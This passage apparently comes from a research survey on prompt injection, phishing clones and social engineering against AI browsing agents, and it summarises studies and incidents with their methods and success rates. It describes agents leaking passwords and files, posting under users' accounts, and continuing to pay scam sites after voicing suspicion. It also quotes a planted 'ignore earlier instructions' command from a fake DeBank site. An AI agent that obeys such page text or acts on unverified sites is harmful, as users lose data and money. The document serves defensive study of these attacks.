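Capsule's second attack, PipeLeak, used a public lead form to misdirect Agentforce again. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the agent took the form's text as a trusted prompt and returned the lead data by email. A list of trusted URLs does not cover email, so the ForcedLeak fix left this way out open. Salesforce had not issued a CVE number or a public advisory when Capsule published. Claw Times reports that the company fixed the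 specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for actions that send email. (Claw Times also says that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak failed to stop the leak completely, but Security Boulevard describes the flaw as patched and STAR Labs lists an official fix.)

Agentforce reads customer records directly and does not browse the web, so neither attack tested a browsing agent. But a browsing agent working in the same CRM would read the same text when it opened the lead's page, and it would have more ways to send the data out. Noma needed a lapsed domain to get past Salesforce's restrictions, whereas a browsing agent can normally open any web address, including one that contains stolen data.

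### Comments on an ordinary website

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested stored injection on four browsing agents. They built City-Explorer, a website about European cities where logged-in visitors could post comments containing text or images. Acting as a visitor, they posted instructions in the comments and then asked an agent to summarise or analyse the page. Brave's attack on the Comet browser also began with a Reddit comment.

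An attacker using "task-aligned injection" presents an instruction as help with the user's task. For example, the attacker might post a comment that looks like a notice that the page is out of date and recommends another site for a fuller summary. The agent can treat visiting that site as part of doing the task well, much as Hossen's agents did when a note recommended approving an access review.

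The results depended on what each agent could reach:

- **Do Browser**, an extension in the user's own browser, joined the attacker's Google Meet call with the camera and microphone on. Its stated reason was that this would produce a better summary. It also revealed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in automatically and sent it to the attacker.
- **Browser Use**, an open-source agent that opens a separate browser on the user's computer, read a local system file and submitted its contents to the attacker's site.
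- **OpenOperator**, which runs on a remote machine, reloaded the page until it crashed, after reading text in an image that promised more content.
- **OpenAI's Operator** went to the BBC's website when a comment claimed that City-Explorer was out of date. In another test, it gave the user a summary about New York City that had nothing to do with the page.

In one test, Operator also posted an embarrassing comment under the user's account after the user asked for a summary, said they were going for coffee and told the agent to handle everything "end-to-end". Without such wording, Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator post without asking first. This matters because users who step away are the least able to catch a mistake. Operator was also less likely to warn the user or ask for confirmation when the injected comment was phrased as a recommendation rather than an order.

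The researchers tested Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that stopped the agent's work or redirected it to another site succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and those that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded in 80–100%. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complex attacks for a particular model, so these rates apply to an attacker who can practise beforehand. The paper gives demonstrations but no success rates for Operator. It calls the redirection attack "phishing", but its definition requires only that the agent visit the attacker's chosen site, not that it hand over a password there.

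### Starting and completing the attacker's task

An agent can begin to follow an injection and still fail to do what the attacker wants. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), the attack test mentioned earlier, measures these two outcomes separately. It runs on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker can open issues, write posts and add comments, but can't create pop-ups, change the layout or edit what others have written. Evtimov and colleagues chose these limits partly because the attacker in studies like EIA controls enough of the page to steal card numbers without misdirecting an agent.

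There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project, adding the attacker as an owner or changing the email address on the user's account. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two simple user tasks and two styles of injection, which makes 84 tests. A language model acting as judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether it had turned away from the user's task. A separate program checked the final state of the site to see whether the attacker had got the intended result. The table gives the number of tests, out of 84, in which each agent started and completed the attacker's task when it had no added warning in its prompt:

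| Backend model | What the agent received | Started | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Accessibility tree | 29 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and numbered screenshot | 36 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | Screenshot | 49 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 45 | 3 |
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree | 72 | 14 |

In one successful attack, an injection continued to work after the agent left the page that contained it. The user had asked the agent to upvote a forum post. The attacker's text said that the voting function had moved and gave a link to the user's account settings. The agent kept no memory of earlier pages but could see the current web address, so the attacker had put the next instruction at the end of the link, in a part that the server ignores. On the settings page, the agent read the instruction in the address,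 typed the attacker's email into the form and saved it. An attacker who controls an account's email address can often reset its password.

The attack text in these tests named the user's task, which a real attacker would often have to guess. In a comparison where both agents had a defensive prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started carrying out the attack in 50% of tests when the text named the task and 32% when the text was generic. For GPT-4o, the shares were 23% and 7%. Claude completed none of the generic attacks, and GPT-4o completed one.

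Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between starting and completing an attack "security through incompetence". They reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that the agent sometimes returned to the user's task but often became confused and clicked on irrelevant things while trying to do what the attacker wanted. That protection should weaken as agents improve. The table gives some support for this, since o1 completed 19% of the attacks it started and the other agents completed between 4% and 10%. The agents also used different frameworks, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

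These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's agents can complete much longer tasks, so the low completion rates are a poor guide to current risk. Newer models also vary widely in how well they resist starting an attack, which is separate from whether they can complete it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that injections in interface elements misled six models in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

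### Searching for injections automatically

WASP uses fixed, hand-written text, so it can underestimate what a persistent attacker would achieve. MUZZLE, a system from researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla, searches for where to place an injection and how to word it so that it works against a given agent. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested it on copies of a code-hosting site (Gitea), a forum (Postmill), a classified-ads site and a database administration tool.

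MUZZLE first runs the agent on a harmless task and records which parts of each page it reads. A language model ranks the places where an outsider could write by how visible each is to the agent, what access it requires and how much text fits. MUZZLE also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal as an ordinary task to find the necessary steps. It then puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place, notes where that appears in the model's input and tries different wordings there until one changes the model's next action. Finally, it runs the complete attack. If the agent ignores the text, MUZZLE rewrites it, and if the text never reached the agent, MUZZLE tries another place.

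One successful search took about 15 minutes. The attacker needs to watch the traffic between a copy of the agent and its model while preparing the attack, but afterwards needs only an ordinary user's ability to post. In the final test, MUZZLE wrote the text directly into the site's database, so the test did not check whether the site's filters would have blocked it.

Replies and comments were the best places to inject instructions on all three sites where users post. New forum posts moved down the page so quickly that the agent never saw them. In a separate test, the researchers restricted the injection to an issue's title, and all of the attack texts were too long to fit. Noma had preferred the Description field in Salesforce's form for a similar reason.

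Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks. Their tables show that these are 44 successful runs out of 100 across all agents and goals, not 44 different techniques. Each run could include several attempts. On the forum, with the Browser Use framework, GPT-4o started the attacker's task in 12 of 15 runs and completed it in 7. GPT-4.1 completed all 10 it started, and Qwen3-VL-32B completed all 9.

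The difference between the two GPT models suggests that inability does not fully explain the gap in WASP. Syros and colleagues saw GPT-4o abandon attacks, especially when the next step was irreversible, such as deleting an account. It seems to have reconsidered, whereas GPT-4.1 usually continued. But inability did play a part in other cases. In five runs on Gitea with Browser Use, GPT-4o never managed to install an eavesdropping webhook, a setting that sends a project's events to an outside address. The researchers attribute this to the long form it had to fill in.

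The framework also affected how often the agent completed an attack. With GPT-4o on Gitea, Browser Use completed 3 of the 11 attacks it started, while Agent-E completed 7 of 9. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a success or failure result for each step, so it has little chance of detecting that the browser component has started following the attacker's instructions.

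Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attack texts with WASP's template, using 10 runs on each of three sites. MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 26 of the 30 runs and the template in 6. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack, but it shows that a tailored text, once found, can work repeatedly. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against prompt injection.

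In two further scenarios, the injection was on one site and the damage was on another. A reply to a classified ad told the agent to go to the database tool and delete a table of orders. The agent started to do this in all five runs and succeeded in two. In the other scenario, text on Gitea led the agent to start deleting the user's forum account in four runs, and it succeeded in one. In both scenarios, the agent was not already logged in to the second site, so it used stored credentials to log in. A stored script on the first site could not have done this, because it would not have had the passwords or control of the other site's pages.

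The highest success rate with GPT-4o came from a forum reply that sent the agent to an attacker-run page. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 hesitated when an injection simply told them to reveal a password. MUZZLE therefore presented the page as a verification step required to continue the user's task, and GPT-4o entered the username and password in four of five runs.

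## Cloned websites and fake login forms

The forum reply that got a password out of GPT-4o depended on a second page, which the attacker also ran. An attacker who clones a whole site controls every page the agent sees there, and so writes all of the observation *s*ₜ and each later one (*s*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₂ and so on) until the agent leaves the site. A duplicated field injected into someone else's page changes only part of *s*ₜ, and the genuine server supplies whatever comes next.

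An attacker who controls the next page can split a suspicious request into ordinary steps. One page can say that visitors must log in, the next can hold the login form, and another can require an identity number as "verification". *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents handle passwords, found that agents that had submitted a login to a fake page also completed the follow-up form that collected identity and financial details.

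A clone can also show the same fake form in the screenshot, the HTML and the accessibility tree. The invisible duplicated field was in the HTML but not in SeeAct's screenshot, so the agent at least planned the right action. Missing login cookies help the attacker too, because the agent arrives logged out and the genuine site might also show a logged-out visitor a login prompt. The attacker can even serve agents a different page from the one people see. The main thing the attacker cannot copy is the genuine site's address.

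### Lookalike shops and how agents reach them

In November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* described a surge in copies of brands' online shops. Harrison Tang, co-founder of the data company Spokeo, said scammers could use AI to build a convincing copy, with the brand's logo, product pictures and descriptions, within hours. By 15 November, Spokeo had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands.

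A fake Converse shop, for example, used the address `converseshop.us.com`. The address ends in .com, although CBS News, citing Tang, described it as using the .us suffix, which is reserved for US residents. A private company sells names under `us.com` to the public, so whoever registered `converseshop` there needed no connection with the brand. An agent that checks only whether the address contains the brand's name would not detect the fake.

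An AI system can also recommend a fake shop, so a user can end up at one without clicking on a suspicious link. Podqi, a company that monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other tools where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. In one case, Perplexity recommended a fake shop as the official site of the streetwear brand Stussy. The 18% includes sites that were merely invalid, and the tools were answering questions, not buying anything, so the figure does not measure how often a shopping agent would pay a scammer.

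Advertisements can also lead to fake sites. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a Google search for a television on wheels in which the top sponsored result led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. The page behind the ad redirected visitors to a different domain after about a second. The shop displayed fake trust seals and counters suggesting that stock was running out. According to Google's own AI summary, ALDI did not sell such a television.

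Browsers warn about known phishing sites, but new copies appear faster than the warnings. Wu, Liu and colleagues cite a measurement in which Google Safe Browsing, the list behind many of these warnings, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so.

For *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio copied a Walmart shop with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI tool for building websites, and told the Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. Safe Browsing did not block the page. According to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, Comet completed the purchase and handed over financial details despite an odd logo and the wrong address. Guardio repeated the test several times, and Comet only occasionally stopped to ask the user to finish the purchase (The Hacker News, 2025). Guardio assumed that a person had already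 reached the shop through an ad, spam or a manipulated search result, so the test does not show whether Comet would have chosen the shop itself.

### A login that the task does not require

The user in Guardio's test had asked for a purchase, which normally involves giving payment details. Guo and colleagues studied whether a cloned page could obtain personal data when the user's task didn't require a login. In their attack, LoginTrap, a pop-up on the cloned page leads to a fake login page. The attacker knows nothing about the user's task or the agent.

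Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices. The agent plans to enter the dates, sort the results and report the cheapest. The cloned page then shows a pop-up that presents login as a condition for continuing, with a login button and a close button. If the agent treats login as required, it adds logging in as the first step of its plan and clicks the login button. The next page has fields for sensitive information, which the agent fills in with what the user has told it, as part of the hotel comparison.

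Guo and colleagues add one input to the formula for the agent's action:

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, *B*, *A*ₜ)

Here *B* is background information about the user, such as an account name or a phone number. The pop-up changes *s*ₜ, and the attack succeeds when values from *B* end up in the fake form. The pop-up itself does not request these values. According to the paper, asking for private data immediately would expose the attacker's purpose more directly than a login request does.

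The pop-up's wording has to suit the page because a reason for logging in to a shop may make no sense on a page of bus timetables. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate this wording without access to the real tasks. The model summarised each page, predicted what visitors might do there and wrote a harmless practice task that did not mention logging in. It then wrote statements giving different reasons for needing a login.

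Two simulated agents tried the practice task with each draft on the page. One of them had an extra reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. The program accepted a draft only if both agents moved towards the login button. Otherwise, it took the better failures and combined, lengthened, shortened or reworded them before trying again. This resembles fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many varied inputs to find one that makes it fail. MUZZLE also refines its text by trial and error, but it observes the agent it is attacking. LoginTrap needs only a stand-in. (Guardio's later research, in Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, considered a further source of feedback for scammers, the reasoning that an AI browser reveals as it decides what is safe to click.)

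The fake login page also matches the clone. A language model wrote its short description based on what the copied site offers, so the request for data seems to come from the same service.

### Results on 80 cloned pages

Guo and colleagues cloned 80 live pages used in Mind2Web tasks and kept 1,175 of those tasks. The pages covered travel, services, information, shopping and entertainment. Each run began with a fresh browser and allowed at most five steps. The researchers recorded login entry when the agent clicked the fake login button, and attack success when it also entered the user's synthetic personal data in the fake form, whether or not it submitted the form.

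The researchers first kept the framework fixed and varied the model. Browser Use ran with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and entered data in 86%. Once an agent had clicked the button, it therefore went on to leak data about 92% of the time:

P(data entered | login clicked) = 0.86 / 0.93 ≈ 0.92

They also counted a page as exploitable if the attack worked at least once in nine attempts (three tasks, each repeated three times). All 80 pages were exploitable with all four models. This measure is generous to the attacker, because an attack that worked only 30% of the time would have a 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%, chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. The number of attempts needed is more informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 typically leaked data on the first attempt,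 while GPT-4o needed more attempts on several types of page.

The second test used GPT-4o in every run and varied the framework. The three frameworks were Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. LiteWebAgent first describes an action and then finds the matching page element, while Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking progress. Login entry rates ranged from 84% to 94%. Attack success rates ranged from 68% to 89% and averaged 79%. On a few pages, the attack failed in all nine attempts with LiteWebAgent and Skyvern.

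Both the frameworks and the models differed more in how often they finished the fake login than in how often they started it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 often clicked the button but then left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task, though they had not necessarily recognised the page as fake. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were better at finishing what they started, so they gave away the data more often. Guo and colleagues suggest that Skyvern's checking component has a similar effect, because it checks whether the plan is progressing and can push the agent to complete the login once that is part of the plan. LiteWebAgent's extra step of matching a description to an element gives it more chances to fail.

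This is the same problem that Evtimov and colleagues called "security through incompetence", but that protection is even weaker for login forms. Agents routinely fill in login forms, and doing so takes only a few steps, while deleting a project or changing an account setting can take many on an unfamiliar site.

### What the 86% leaves out

The agents in the LoginTrap tests started on the cloned page. In practice, an attacker would first have to get them there, so the overall chance of a leak is the chance that an agent reaches the clone multiplied by the chance of a leak once it is there. If an ad brought one agent in a hundred to the clone, the 86% leak rate on that page would amount to 0.86% of all agents.

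The clones and the login page also ran in a local test environment, so there was no realistic lookalike address for the agent to compare with the genuine one or for a phishing list to include. The test therefore provides little evidence about agents that check addresses carefully.

The task's background included the personal data, so the model could read it and might reasonably conclude that the user expected the model to use it. Many real tasks would not include such data. A password manager that fills in a login only at the site's genuine address would not supply the login to the clone.

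GPT-4o wrote and screened the pop-ups, and it was also one of the models attacked and the only one used to compare frameworks. This could have made the wording especially effective against it. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data more consistently after login clicks than GPT-4o did, so the attack also worked on models that had no part in writing it.

### Two campaigns on the public web

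Attackers have already put up fake sites containing text meant for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine report of 6 July, summarises a Zscaler publication of the same title that describes two such campaigns. In both, the attackers filled their pages with search terms to raise them in search results (SEO poisoning) and hid instructions from human visitors.

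One site posed as documentation for a Python library. A developer's agent looking for help with an installation error might find the site and read that the fix was a $3 licence key. The site hid instructions in a block of text outside the visible page and in JSON-LD, a format site owners use to describe their pages to search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give such structured data more weight than ordinary page text. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and produced a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. It also showed the payment options to human visitors, so the scam did not depend on an agent.

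Zscaler built an agent, gave it tools for browsing and simulated payments with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent with a spending limit or a confirmation screen might have stopped. There is no evidence here that a real user's agent paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site charged, and Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier scams.

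The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address ending in .auction. Its hidden text told models to ignore earlier instructions, treat the site as the official one and rank it first in answers about DeBank. It also told them not to mention the word "Auction", the clearest sign in the address that the site was fake. The page's structured data, written in JSON-LD, falsely named the genuine DeBank site as the publisher.

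For this site, Zscaler asked the 26 models to judge which addresses were trustworthy. None accepted the fake when they also had the genuine site's content. Only GPT-5.4 accepted it when the models had other web pages but not the genuine site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when they had the fake page alone. Zscaler concludes that a known genuine reference helps, but one error out of 26 is barely different from none. If the missing reference caused the errors, it is also odd that GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other pages to compare but not when it had the fake page alone. The models did not log in or enter anything, so the test does not show that accepting the address would lead to the loss of a user's data.

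Ahmed and colleagues provide much stronger evidence on giving agents a reference to check links against. They invented 15 online services and asked agents to log in through a given link in 512 scenarios, half of which used an unsafe link. Across seven models, the rate of leaking information in the unsafe scenarios ranged from 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5-mini's rate was 71.9% without security guidance and 22.4% when it was given the official domain and told to compare it with the link.

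Each model was also tested on the correct address over an unencrypted connection, so some of those leaks did not involve a clone. The researchers count this connection as unsafe because someone on the network could read the password. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of these cases but in only 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain. Its overall rate of 31.2% therefore understates how well it recognised misspelled addresses.

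### Agents that suspect a scam and continue

Recognising a fake site protects the user only if the agent then stops. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, tested this on 91 scam sites that they built themselves. Each agent had a fictional user's personal data, and the researchers recorded whether critical items such as a social security number, payment card or password reached the attacker. They ran four models in about 7,500 sessions, with guidance that ranged from none to an instruction to stop before every submission and consider whether the site was safe. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a critical leak at these two extremes:

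| Model | No guidance | Told to reflect before submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.0 | 36.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 60.7 |
| All four | 72.7 | 49.4 |

A separate language model then checked the agents' reasoning for signs that they had found the site suspicious. With the reflection instruction, agents leaked critical data in 35.9% of sessions where they had voiced suspicion and 66.1% of sessions where they had not. Roy and colleagues emphasise the 30.2-percentage-point difference, which they call the "detection–action gap". The name is confusing because the difference shows that suspicion went with less leakage, while the 35.9% figure measures the failure to act on suspicion.

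The overall rate of 49.4% gives a sense of how common that failure is. If all three figures cover the same sessions, and *f* is the share in which the agent voiced suspicion, then:

0.359*f* + 0.661(1 − *f*) = 0.494, so *f* ≈ 0.55

Sessions in which the agent was suspicious but leaked anyway would then make up about 20% of all sessions (0.55 × 0.359) and two in five of the leaks. Better recognition could not have prevented those leaks unless the agents also acted differently once they were suspicious.

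Llama 4 Scout made the remark in the paper's title as it signed off, after it had already submitted a social security number and card details, so its suspicion came too late to prevent the disclosure. In other sessions, the agents explained their doubts first and then gave themselves a reason to continue, such as text on the form describing it as secure.

Roy and colleagues report no leaks on ten legitimate sites that requested the same kinds of data, and take this as evidence that the attacks caused the leaks. But they define a leak as critical data reaching an attacker's server, and a legitimate site may not involve such a server. The 0% leak rate therefore does not show whether the agents were more or less careful on those sites.

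Wu, Liu and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in newer models. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and gave six agents ordinary tasks to complete on them, such as booking a rental. The agents took the harmful final step in 11% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in up to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 45% of these failures, the agent had first mentioned a specific risk. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of the ones that had deceived them. But the question prompted them to look for a scam, so they may not have recognised the problem while doing the original task.

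The agents often justified continuing by pointing to the user's request. In one case, an agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual, then paid it as part of the booking the user had asked for. The agents were much more careful with secrets, going ahead in only 2% of scams that requested passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, compared with 28% of those that involved payments.

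The 2% in *ScamWorld* is far below LoginTrap's 86%, which may be partly because its models are newer. The sites also differed. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure that every scam site displayed a clear warning sign before the final step, whereas a careful clone of a genuine site might have no such sign except its address. Hiding the address from the agents made little difference to their results, so they were mostly judging what the pages contained. Their low rate for passwords is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a good copy.

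### Persuasion without an injected command

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) set out to study social engineering, the manipulation that human scammers use, "without any prompt injection". They call the attack AgentBait. They built 500 tasks with pages designed to get the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or give away personal or highly sensitive data. The pages used familiar lures, such as an official-looking notice, a prize, or a claim that most other users had already agreed. Across five frameworks running GPT-4o, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of tasks. Averages for individual frameworks ranged from 62.6% for Skyvern to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent.

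The most effective lure presented the harmful action as one more step of the user's task (76.0%), narrowly ahead of impersonating a trusted organisation (75.8%). Urgency, which is common in phishing emails, was the least effective of the five lures (62.6%). Roy and colleagues also found no clear effect when they compared matched sites with and without urgency, which they explain by saying that a countdown does not make an agent feel rushed.

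To separate different kinds of deception, Wu, Hong and colleagues varied two things. One was whether the lure contradicted information the agent already had, such as a bank's correct domain. The other was how the attacker's action related to the user's goal. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Lure | Action contradicts the goal | Action goes beyond the goal but seems to fit | Action matches the goal |
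|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts what the agent knows | 53.4 | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Does not contradict it | 55.4 | 75.2 | Not counted as an attack |

Whether agents failed depended far more on how the request related to the user's goal than on whether the page contradicted information they had. They were most likely to fail when the user wanted the action and only the setting was wrong, as when a user wants to confirm an account but the request comes from a misspelled bank address. Having the correct information helped little because the agents seldom used it to check the page.

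In a smaller test on a course registration form, the agents followed the attacker's unwanted steps more than half the time even without persuasive text. They did what the attacker wanted 55.0% of the time with no such text, and 78.4% of the time when the form presented the extra steps as part of registering for the right course. The rates for each framework look like fractions of 12 trials, so the exact difference is uncertain.

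These tests used simplified pages. When the researchers cloned 26 real websites and added pop-ups, the attack success rate fell by 12.4%. It was above 70% after they excluded runs in which the agent crashed, got lost or could not operate the page. The adjusted rate is useful for measuring how readily agents comply with the attack, but it leaves out cases in which the agent crashed before giving away the user's card number.

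### Injection or ordinary phishing?

Researchers disagree about whether such attacks are prompt injection. Guo and colleagues describe LoginTrap as "phishing-style" indirect prompt injection, while Wu, Hong and colleagues treat a very similar pop-up as social engineering, which they define to exclude injection. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a phishing attacker only needs to misrepresent who will receive the information, and does not need to tell the agent to ignore its safeguards or abandon the user's goal.

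OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. The company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly rely on a plausible story. Its example is an email that looks like a colleague's follow-up on a company reorganisation and instructs the assistant to send out an employee's details. In testing, this worked half the time. A filter that looks for malicious commands has little to detect in such a message, since it would have to work out that the story is untrue. OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, and whose employer limits the refunds they can give.

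The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison of prompt injection to social engineering, which OpenAI had also made when announcing a security update for its Atlas browser. According to the article, phishing exploits people's inattention, trust and haste, which training can help them resist, while prompt injection exploits a language model's inability to reliably separate its user's instructions from an attacker's, which is a technical flaw. On this view, calling the flaw social engineering makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do, and shifts responsibility from the company to its users.

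The Decoder's argument is strongest for the fake DeBank site, which contained hidden text meant to instruct the model. A model that never took instructions from web pages would ignore that text, but it could still buy a watch from the fake Walmart, because the user had asked for the purchase and the shop supplied only a price and a checkout form. Even with the flaw fixed, the agent would still have to work out whether the shop is genuine, as a person does.

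LoginTrap falls between these cases. "Log in to continue" can be an order or a true statement about how a site works, and an agent that ignored all such statements could not use many genuine sites. The model without the flaw would still have to judge whether the statement was true and whether the task justified entering a password.

Attacks can be classified more usefully by whether the agent's action would have been acceptable if the genuine organisation had received the data or money. Buying the watch from the real Walmart would have been fine, so the agent was mistaken about the recipient, and checking the address could have caught the error. Approving a stranger's access to an account because of a recommendation in a support ticket would be wrong even on the genuine site, so checking the address would not help. The fake Python documentation is closer to the support ticket, because it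 had no genuine counterpart whose address the agent could have compared, and the user had asked for help with code, not a purchase.

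## Page content that reaches the agent but not the person

The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found contained instructions to agents in off-screen text and JSON-LD, where human visitors would not see them. Attackers can either add text that the agent reads but the browser does not display, as in this case, or recognise the agent when it connects and send it a different page, which is known as cloaking.

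### Hidden text in an ordinary page

Hidden text reaches the model only if it is in the version of the page that the framework passes on. A model that receives the full HTML gets everything in the table below. Many tools instead pass on extracted text, which is what remains after a program removes the HTML tags.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested text extraction on a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI assistants, such as to email out configuration files or to say that a £52 subscription was free. The extractor dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image's alt text (the description a browser can use in place of the picture). It kept the other four, which were in a block styled not to display, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element and a visible note. The extractor ignores the page's styling, so it doesn't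 distinguish text a browser would show from text it would hide.

The table combines these results with the usual rules by which browsers build the accessibility tree.

| Where the text is | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block styled `display: none` | Yes, if the extractor ignores styling | No | No |
| Transparent text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text in the background colour, or too small to see | Yes | Yes | No |
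| Text positioned off-screen | Yes | Yes, unless the framework drops it | No |
| HTML comment | No | No | No |
| Alt text | Usually not | Yes, as the image's name | Only if the image fails to load |
| Aria-label | Usually not | Yes, as the element's name | No |
| JSON-LD and `meta` tags | Usually not | No | No |

Frameworks can change these results. One described in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) removes elements from the tree if they are off-screen, styled not to display or covered by something else. The listed criteria do not include transparent or white text. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia page as HTML, a tree and a screenshot, and a `meta` tag near the start of the HTML is missing from the other two.

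Text that people can't see may not reach agents either. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected instructions to AI systems from public websites. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. Browsers don't display headers or include them in the DOM or the accessibility tree, so most browsing agents would never receive them.

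Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed such text. They took 100 of the instructions, each on a real page, and gave 13 models each page in four forms to summarise. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain extracted text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the displayed page and 0.2% on the server's raw response. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to the loss of signs, present in HTML and snapshots, that an instruction is hidden or out of place. Once extracted, it looks like any other sentence.

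Some runs failed because the page was too long for the model, including 20.3% of the HTML runs. Excluding these failures raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4% (1.1 ÷ 0.797), so they don't explain the difference. But the conversions may have removed some of the instructions, since a header cannot appear in extracted text and a snapshot may omit undisplayed text. Each rate therefore depends on both whether the instructions reached the model and whether the model obeyed them.

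In Saxton's test, the assistants answered the question about bins correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. The test covered one page and three ways of running one person's system.

### An attack through the accessibility tree

An attacker can control an agent through the accessibility tree, even though the tree leaves out HTML's comments, scripts and metadata. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) showed this in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, using an agent that combined the BrowserGym toolkit with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. BrowserGym carries out any reply from the model that has the right syntax.

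The attacker in this case doesn't write a persuasive sentence. A program searches for a string of tokens, called a trigger, that makes the model reply with one exact action. It looks for the trigger that minimises:

−Σᵢ log p(target | beforeᵢ + trigger + afterᵢ)

Here "target" is the action the attacker wants, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. Beforeᵢ and afterᵢ are the parts of prompt *i* on either side of the spot the attacker controls. The model is more likely to produce the target when the sum is lower. Because the sum runs over prompts with different user tasks, the search favours a trigger that works whatever the user asks for.

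The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's internal calculations to find promising replacements for individual tokens, tries them and keeps the best. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the model, and anyone can download Llama.

For each of five real websites, Johnson and colleagues prepared a trigger using 25 user tasks and tested it on 200. The agent performed the attacker's action in at least 83% of tests on every site. On a brewery-tour site, for example, it clicked a banner advertisement. The researchers inserted the triggers into prompts that BrowserGym had already built from the pages, so they did not test which hiding methods would get a trigger into the prompt. They suggest hiding triggers in transparent text, a web address or CSS. According to the table, `display: none` would normally defeat the attack by keeping the trigger out of the tree.

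A trigger designed to steal passwords was less reliable on unfamiliar pages. The researchers developed it on copies of eight login pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent gave away both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of the two on six. In their scenario, a malicious browser extension adds the trigger to the page, but such an extension could usually read the login form without an agent. Triggers made for the five websites also failed on two other models of similar size, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

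### Sending the agent a different page

Anyone who opens a page's source code can find text hidden in its HTML. Cloaking avoids this, because only the agent receives the text. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, a September 2025 paper from the software security company JFrog, describes a server that checks each visitor for signs of an agent:

- a user-agent string, the name a browser gives for itself with each request, or an IP address that the agent's developer has published
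- traces of automation software, such as the browser property `navigator.webdriver` being true
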